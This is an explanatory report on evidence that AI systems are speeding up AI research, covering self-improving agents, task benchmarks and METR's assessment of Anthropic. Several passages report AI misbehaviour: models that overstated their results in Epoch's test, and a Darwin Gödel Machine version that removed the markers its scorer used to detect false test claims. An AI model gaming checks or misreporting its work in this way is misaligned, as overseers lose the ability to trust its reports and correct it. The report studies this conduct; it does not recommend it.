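*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 12 November 2026) considers what METR's published assessment of Anthropic's pace means for these limits. Davidson divides the loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Chips matter most for the second link. If they were a strict limit, extra labour would have made little difference, because computing power hadn't started growing faster. But extra labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress. Davidson concludes that this rules out the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse.

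If the production function has equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thinking could at most double the pace, so that value is now hard to believe. Doubling the pace takes 5.4 times as much thinking with an elasticity of 0.7, 4.6 times as much with 0.8, and four times as much with 1. Nobody can measure the quality-adjusted amount of thinking in a laboratory well enough to tell these three values apart. But unlimited thinking could multiply the pace by at most 5 with an elasticity of 0.7 and at most 16 with 0.8, while with 1 there is no limit.

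Davidson therefore says that limits could still plausibly take effect somewhat later, and that he always thought this kind most likely. The doubling also provides little evidence about scale-dependent algorithms, because Anthropic's training runs kept growing throughout. METR's statement that it could foresee no bottlenecks is some evidence against such limits.

His inference assumes that labour caused the doubling. Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. The larger that share, the less the doubling shows about chips. But the doubling would then be evidence that research effort produces more progress than people thought, which would strengthen the third link.

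He moved strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards, which he thinks could still go either way. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Which limits would stop a one-year loop

A limit can stop a one-year loop only if AI researchers have no way around it within the year. Scale-dependent algorithms are the most serious candidate. If most improvements work only in larger training runs, AI researchers would have to wait for new data centres, and in a year they would get no more new chips than laboratories get now. If research strictly required near-frontier experiments, the effect would be nearly the same, because better algorithms wouldn't let researchers run more of them.

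If smaller experiments are good enough, a shortage of chips would slow the loop but not stop it. With a cap of 16, a company could still make several years of ordinary progress in the first year before slowing down. With an elasticity of 0.9 or more, it might not notice the limit during that year.

If AI research always needed human judgement, the loop couldn't sustain itself in world (a), because people can't think much faster than they do now. But the one-year argument starts from a system that can learn to do AI research, which includes judgement, so the year doesn't begin while the system still lacks it. A shortage of data about research skills could delay that start by months or years. Once AI can do the research, missing data from other fields would mostly slow the later progress to superintelligence, and that delay alone could be longer than a year.

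## How much AI research AI systems can do on their own

Researchers have tested how much AI research current systems can do, from programs that edit their own code to agents that take on a whole research question. The agents have done worse on more open-ended questions.

### Programs that rewrite part of themselves

An AI system can improve its work without improving itself. For example, a model may criticise its first answer and write a better one, but start the next task unchanged. Liu and colleagues explain that the improvement lasts only if something reusable changes, such as the connections inside the model or the scaffolding around it.

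In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that changes its own scaffolding. The system keeps an archive of every working version of the agent. In each iteration it picks one, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version reads the records of tasks it failed, then proposes and makes a change to its own source code. The new version attempts a set of coding problems and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

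After 80 iterations, the agent's best version solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test drawn from real software projects, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were practical, such as a tool for viewing part of a file and a routine that writes several solutions and picks the best. The language model inside the agent, the tests, and the rules for choosing which version to modify stayed the same throughout.

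Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification, so the improver never got better. That version reached 39% on SWE-bench, which suggests that ordinary optimisation accounts for about 19 of the full system's 30-point gain and recursion for the other 11. Each run took about two weeks, so they did very few, and the split is rough. But it is one of the few direct measurements of what recursion adds.

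AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on other programs instead of its own code. People supply a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, and the best-scoring programs become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

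In this case an AI system shortened the training of the next version of the model it runs on, which completes one cycle of self-improvement. But the saving was only 1%. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that equals a little over three days of ordinary progress, and halving the training time would take 69 such savings. DeepMind's paper describes the gains as moderate and says the feedback took months.

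In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, left an agent to tune the training of a small language model for about two days. The agent found around 20 helpful changes, mostly adjustments to existing settings, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Some of the apparent improvements in the project came only from changing the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a program's random choices, so they were luck. Karpathy wrote that the adjustments were real but weren't yet novel research, and that the agents seemed "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

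### Whether the gains compound

Most of these systems improve quickly and then level off, as the agents did in Prime Intellect's speedrun and in the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

Systems that retrain their own model have a different problem. In R-Zero, a 2025 system that Liu and colleagues include in their survey, one copy of a model sets problems and another tries to solve them, and both learn from the results. Nobody supplies the answers, so the system treats the solver's most common answer as correct. As the problems got harder, the accuracy of those answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, so each round trained the solver on less accurate data than the last.

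An agent that improves the scaffolding around a fixed model will eventually run out of useful changes, but a better model can start again from a higher level. Zhang and colleagues found that scaffolding their system developed with one model also helped other models. So levelling off within one run doesn't show that progress would level off over several generations of models. That progress can sustain itself only if the agents help make the next model better.

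There are early signs that AI systems can contribute important research ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises interviews that OpenAI held with its researchers. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a more important contribution than a faster matrix routine, because pre-training determines much of what a model can do. However, these are recollections from people at one company about two models, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from Codex.

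### Tasks that researchers hand over

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on everyday research. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measures success by having an AI agent classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers gave to coding agents. It leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and sorts the rest by how long each would take a person.

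In November OpenAI published newer results in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Without human intervention, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

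The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the overall rise could come from better models, from researchers making better choices about what to delegate, or from both. Researchers also have little reason to give an agent a task they expect it to fail. The 46% therefore applies only to delegated tasks and would probably be lower for a random sample of research work.

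The two task lengths allow a rough estimate of how long a task agents can reliably complete. METR usually fits an S-shaped curve to success rates against the logarithm of the time the tasks take humans. The last two rows of the table give the results of fitting such a curve to OpenAI's figures.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
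| Task length at 50% success (fitted) | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Task length at 80% success (fitted) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. If the curves are roughly right, the length of task that agents complete half the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the length they complete reliably barely changed. Agents improved mostly by sometimes succeeding at long tasks they used to fail.

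Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion. He compares the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he puts the benchmark estimate at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes, close to the 16 minutes in the table.

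One objection Naam lists is that some real tasks are impossible. Researchers may ask for a bug fix when the bug is somewhere else, or for an improvement that doesn't exist, and no agent could reach 80% success if many tasks were like this. If 15% of the October tasks were impossible, the fitted task length for the rest would be 33 minutes at 80% success and 3.5 hours at 50%. The objection is a good one, but accounting for it would close only a small part of the gap.

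How much a 46% success rate limits a self-improvement loop depends on whether agents notice their failures. If a project consists of ten tasks of two to four hours each, an agent that tries each task once has about one chance in 2,400 of completing all ten, assuming the outcomes are independent. If the agent recognises every failure and tries again with the same chance of success, it needs an average of 2.2 attempts per task, or 22 for the whole project, which a company could easily afford. In practice, retrying may help less, because an agent that can't write good inference code may fail in the same way each time.

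So far, people have often been the ones who noticed when agents' work needed correcting. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the text that agents produced.

### Longer tasks, and the limits of measuring them

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how METR's time horizon grew faster than expected. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved nearly everything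 in the test.

METR therefore added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The resulting update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI systems can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. A working week is at the upper end of what Cotra expected for the end of the year.

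It is also about 18 times the 2.2 hours fitted to OpenAI's own figures. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original test. A test task has a clear goal and usually a program that checks the answer, while an employee's request may assume knowledge of the company's systems or leave out part of what the employee wants.

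*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty about how long METR's tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

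Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that doublings of the time horizon are not all equally large steps. He used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and allowed any smooth relationship between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Current models' time horizons are well past 30 minutes, so their recent doublings represent more progress than some of the early ones did.

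Neither correction deals with the choice of tasks. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI abilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that most benchmarks of AI research test software engineering, and few test how well a system chooses or ranks research ideas.

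METR's update includes some tasks of that sort. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of METR's own work. METR's researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Scores for designing evaluations are rising nonetheless. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design could meet METR's bar without being useful. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

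### Open-ended research

Even a task that needs judgement is only part of a research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI gave two models a whole research problem. It asked them to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

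The test covered only one problem and two models, so the exact percentages don't mean much. It is also hard to repeat, because once a method is published, later models learn about it in training and can no longer show whether they would have invented it. Epoch tried two newer models that already knew of the method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the problem, so having the idea isn't the only difficulty. Putting an idea into practice also involves many choices that a description leaves out.

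The low scores are compatible with Fable 5's much better result in Prime Intellect's speedrun. There, the model started from a working program and could measure every small change within minutes, so it could make progress by trying many changes and keeping the ones that helped. Someone who wants a new training method first has to decide what to look for, and most early experiments may show no gain even if the direction is right.

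*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two research questions whose human-written papers hadn't come out yet, so the agents had no published answers to draw on. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers from the original projects rejected both results.

Those researchers knew the questions best, but they may also have preferred their own approach, and two projects is a small sample. The study is most informative about where the agents failed. They could write the code and run the experiments, but they didn't produce research that experts would accept. A test that scored only the engineering would have counted both projects as successes. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same criticism of benchmarks in general, since they mostly cover narrow tasks with easily verified results.

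AI systems show a similar gap in ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

### A quarter of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of all its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of the task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one of the company's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

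Anthropic's figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, as The Rundown AI points out. OpenAI counts successes among the tasks people chose to delegate, while Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work. An agent could succeed at every task it receives and still lead only a small part of a company's research.

If Claude took 26% of the work entirely off people's hands and helped with nothing else, the same staff could finish everything in 74% of the time, a 1.35-fold speed-up. Having to supervise Claude would reduce that gain, and Claude's help with the other 74% of the work would increase it, possibly by a lot, so the 26% alone isn't enough to work out the speed-up.

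Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the estimate, which is a weakness because the models in Epoch's test exaggerated their own achievements. A rater equally generous in both months couldn't turn a flat trend into a rise from under 1% to 26%, so Claude's share has probably grown a lot even if the percentages are wrong. Outsiders can't easily check them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the pace of the whole company, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

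The weights matter more for judging whether a loop could sustain itself. Anthropic weights each task by how long it takes people. A research lead might spend one afternoon deciding which of five projects to continue, and that project might then take a team three months. The decision gets almost no weight, although a bad one wastes all three months. By this measure, AI could lead 95% of the work while people still made nearly all the decisions that determine how fast the company progresses.

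A breakdown by type of task would show whether that is happening. Epoch AI's list of research tasks has more than sixty entries, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are Epoch's own judgements, and Epoch calls the list a first attempt, but companies could fill in such a list with data from their own staff.

### Judging a result that no program can check

The agents tend to do well when an external check quickly shows whether an attempt worked, as in tuning a training program, checking a training run or solving a benchmark problem. They struggle when they have to judge the quality of a result themselves, as in designing an evaluation or answering an open research question. How long the task takes a person seems to matter less. GPT-6 Astra can finish a week-long task that has a clear answer, but an agent can spend far less time on a paper and produce something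 worthless.

The most important ability still missing for a self-sustaining loop is research judgement, which means choosing what to investigate and recognising whether the result is real and useful. Without it, more agents produce more results for people to check. OpenAI's researchers already complain about "AI slop". Checking can take considerable work even in mathematics, which has better tools for it than most fields. When OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model in October 2026, it included formal versions of many of the proofs, which a computer can check. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

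Poor judgement also does more damage in a loop than in a single project. In R-Zero, wrong answers from one round became training data for the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed how a system could also corrupt the loop deliberately. Zhang and colleagues tried to reward versions of the system that stopped claiming to have run tests they hadn't run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring system used to detect such claims. People noticed this by reading the code, so a loop that ran without people would need an AI system to notice such cheating and reject it.

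The loop might run for a while without much judgement, because agents can try thousands of small changes and keep whatever works. But tuning existing methods has limits, as the agents' flattening progress suggests, and an agent that tests everything on a small model would often miss changes whose benefit depends on scale, such as the transformer. Testing everything on a large model would take more chips than any company has, so someone has to choose which changes to test at that scale.

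A better reason to expect fast progress is that the results of AI research can eventually be checked. Companies can find out whether a new training method improves a large model, even if it takes months. They also have records of many thousands of past experiments, including failed ones, and could train models on them to predict outcomes. There is some evidence that this works. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts.

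Choosing between two ideas someone else has written down is easier than thinking of a good one, and the records contain little about directions nobody tried. Still, models may be able to learn this sort of judgement from data the companies already own. One researcher OpenAI interviewed had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

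## How much AI has already sped up the laboratories

AI could lead a quarter of a company's research work without speeding up its progress, if people spent the time saved checking results or waiting for chips. Measuring the speed-up requires comparing how quickly the company's models improved before and after AI began to help. The most thorough outside attempt is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase.

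Earlier measurements mostly covered individual programmers or test scores across the whole field. They had several problems that also affect the newer estimate.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

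One likely reason is that the tools of the time wrote code that looked finished but wasn't. METR gave an AI agent a small set of the same tasks, and its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). Agents have improved since, but in March 2026 project maintainers would still have rejected about half of the solutions by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, according to METR's *Notes*.

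The 19% figure applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code unusually well, so it is weak evidence about a laboratory in late 2026. Their mistaken beliefs are more relevant today, because they were skilled people judging their own work and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers a repeat of the experiment with newer tools and more people. Programmers who had been in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which AI would help most.

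Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 80% on three of them and by 5% on the other seven, an average saving of 27.5%. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful. People had also begun to run several agents at once while doing something else, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

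In May 2026 METR published a survey that asked people how much value AI added to their work. Surveys are cheap to run and can include people who would refuse to work without AI, but they rely on people's own judgement of how much AI helps them, and that kind of judgement was wrong in the first trial.

That month METR also criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of its own staff. Anthropic had cited the survey in its February 2026 risk report when arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR replied that the survey provided little evidence either way because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review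 of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered, was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

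### Whether progress across the field has sped up

Researchers can also ignore how people work and look only at whether models are improving faster. Epoch AI tried this in April 2026 with four measures: its general capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

Epoch had to put models on a common scale even when they had taken different tests. For the mathematics index, it assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

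P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. One unit more ability raises this to 73%, and a second unit to 88%. The fourth unit raises it only from 95% to 98%, which is easy to lose in random variation. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, a test can hardly tell them apart.

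Epoch then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It compared them by fitting each curve to the data up to some point, checking how well the curve predicted the next six months, and repeating the test with one more observation each time. On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep bending upwards did nearly as well, so the data can't show whether the pace has settled at a new rate or is still rising.

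WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, which may be too little to detect a change.

The acceleration began in late 2024, when AI was doing very little research, and it coincided with a training method that people had developed. So the pace of AI progress can double or triple without any help from AI.

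Combining companies' revenue can also mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total would have grown faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth rate had risen. This is one reason to study a single company.

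### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and staff surveys. METR took no payment. It is funded by donations, although AI companies let it use their models for free (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

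The unreleased models made a large difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR could use the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. That date shows when a model could start helping with research, which may be long before its public release, if it is released at all. However, METR worked from records and didn't test the unreleased models itself.

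The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in the last year as it would have made in nearly two years at the earlier pace.

It is hard to tell from one year of data whether the pace has increased or scores have jumped once. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year. If the pace doubles, they rise by 20 points this year and 20 next year. If one unusually good model adds 10 points and the pace stays the same, they rise by 20 this year but only 10 next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the released models alone would support a single jump, at Claude Mythos. Later, unreleased models continued to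 improve at the faster pace, which made a lasting change more plausible. Including the most recent of these also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. For example, nobody knows how task difficulty is distributed, and a different assumption can stretch or compress the top of the scale, where all the recent models are. Brinsa reports that such changes produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

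When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that the 1.9 exaggerates its acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 less informative about Anthropic. METR also mentioned that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. A company that catches up after falling behind will seem to accelerate, partly because it can learn from what its competitors have done.

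METR's overall judgement of "around twice" therefore draws on more than the index. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion.

### From a doubled pace to AI's part in it

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. In the main estimate, the pace is 1.9 times its earlier level, an increase of 0.9. Eighty percent of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Multiplying the effects of the different causes instead of adding them gives nearly the same answer, since 1.9^0.8 is 1.67.

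The table repeats the first calculation for METR's other estimates, and for a smaller contribution from AI.

| METR's analysis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | AI-driven speed-up if AI caused 80% | AI-driven speed-up if AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
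| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

All of these speed-ups are relative to the earlier period, when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI, especially in 2025. The speed-up would therefore be somewhat larger compared with a company that used no AI.

METR was confident that training compute hadn't grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably mattered a lot when the pace first picked up in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

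Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects more systematically that training compute doesn't include the chips used for experiments. If AI lets researchers test far more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more of those chips. Part of the acceleration then comes from the extra chips, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below 50%.

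He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect if labour and research computing grow by the same factor. Applying this to METR's 80% gives 44%, which would put the AI-driven speed-up at about 1.4 times.

Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, so his argument depends on whether the company could get them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates its computing power and gives a first snapshot. A few more snapshots would help test his assumption.

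The answer also depends partly on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments only because AI had made experiments more productive, then without AI the experiments would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips, and 80% may be a fair figure. But a loop that needs more chips each time it speeds up can't run on software alone. If Tadepalli is right, the extra chips also weaken Davidson's argument about bottlenecks, which assumed that extra labour had doubled the pace without them.

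### How much faster the researchers would have to be

A doubled pace implies a much larger gain for the researchers themselves. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling in three steps.

Cotra reasons that model capability depends on algorithms as well as training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. She estimates about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if algorithms normally supply between half and two thirds of progress. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole doubling.

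Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips for experiments follows its old trend, labour has to grow by the square of the improvement, so a two- to threefold improvement takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

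She means an equal speedup of everything researchers do, including meetings and thinking, as if they lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applied the same definition to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, and called a gain that large very unlikely.

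In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's figure of 10. The similarity may be a coincidence. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the 2025 trial is a good reason to do the same.

Other evidence points to a smaller gain. Kwa (2026) calculated from the amount of code that AI speeds up researchers by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8. The higher figure implies that software progress is 1.77 times as fast. If algorithms supply half to two thirds of all progress, models would improve 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast overall, less than the 1.7 that follows from METR's figures. Anthropic itself says that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

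Part of the difference may be real change, since the code figures are from the spring and METR's judgement is about October. AI may also help researchers in ways other than writing code, which Kwa left out. But extra research chips could explain some of the difference, as could the 1.9 being too high. Tadepalli's objection would reduce Cotra's figure considerably. If labour and research chips grow by the same factor, labour only has to grow 2.5-fold, instead of 6.25-fold, for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast.

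### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the key evidence. It said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and intermediate measures of research speed. METR kept control over its conclusions and could still say where they depended on something it had to leave out.

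So readers can check the index but not the attribution. The 80% is METR's subjective guess, and nearly all of its reasons are redacted. Seeing them might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

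METR disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also needs companies' goodwill to get this kind of access again, which could make it reluctant to criticise them. Neither conflict would obviously bias METR towards finding a large speed-up, particularly since Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's conclusion.

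A more important limitation is that AECI consists of tasks with clear answers, the same kind of tasks on which Epoch found the earlier acceleration. The index could therefore rise twice as fast while a model's research judgement improved at the old rate. METR's conclusion applies only to "well-specified tasks", and METR says the connection with broader abilities is uncertain. Many of the tests in the index are also close to saturation, so recent gains are harder to measure and could be overstated or understated.

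### Why METR saw no bottleneck ahead

METR nevertheless found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, it observed neither bottlenecks nor strong diminishing returns. METR had looked for them in unusually detailed records, including data on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power that went to each, and Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's performance. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can see only fragments of the reasoning.

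In an interview, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they were trying far more ideas. If chips had already been the tightest limit, writing code faster would have lengthened the queue for them and added few experiments. This researcher, at least, still had untested ideas and enough computing power to test them.

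AI had yet to take over a large part of the work. METR found that it couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life". If most of the speed-up so far has come from AI helping people, more autonomous work by AI could add to it.

This is reasonable evidence that progress wouldn't stall within months. It is weaker evidence about much faster research, which limits could still slow, as Davidson acknowledged. Reassigning chips to experiments may also have relieved a shortage that will return once Anthropic has no more to reassign.

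METR's researchers hadn't expected so large an effect, according to Mowshowitz. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. An evaluator trying to confirm its own expectations would more likely have reported a lower number, so the surprise makes the estimate slightly more credible.

### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic has committed itself to treating a large enough speed-up as a warning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which it sets out how it will handle growing risks, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra explains, the company meets it when two things are true:

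- Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

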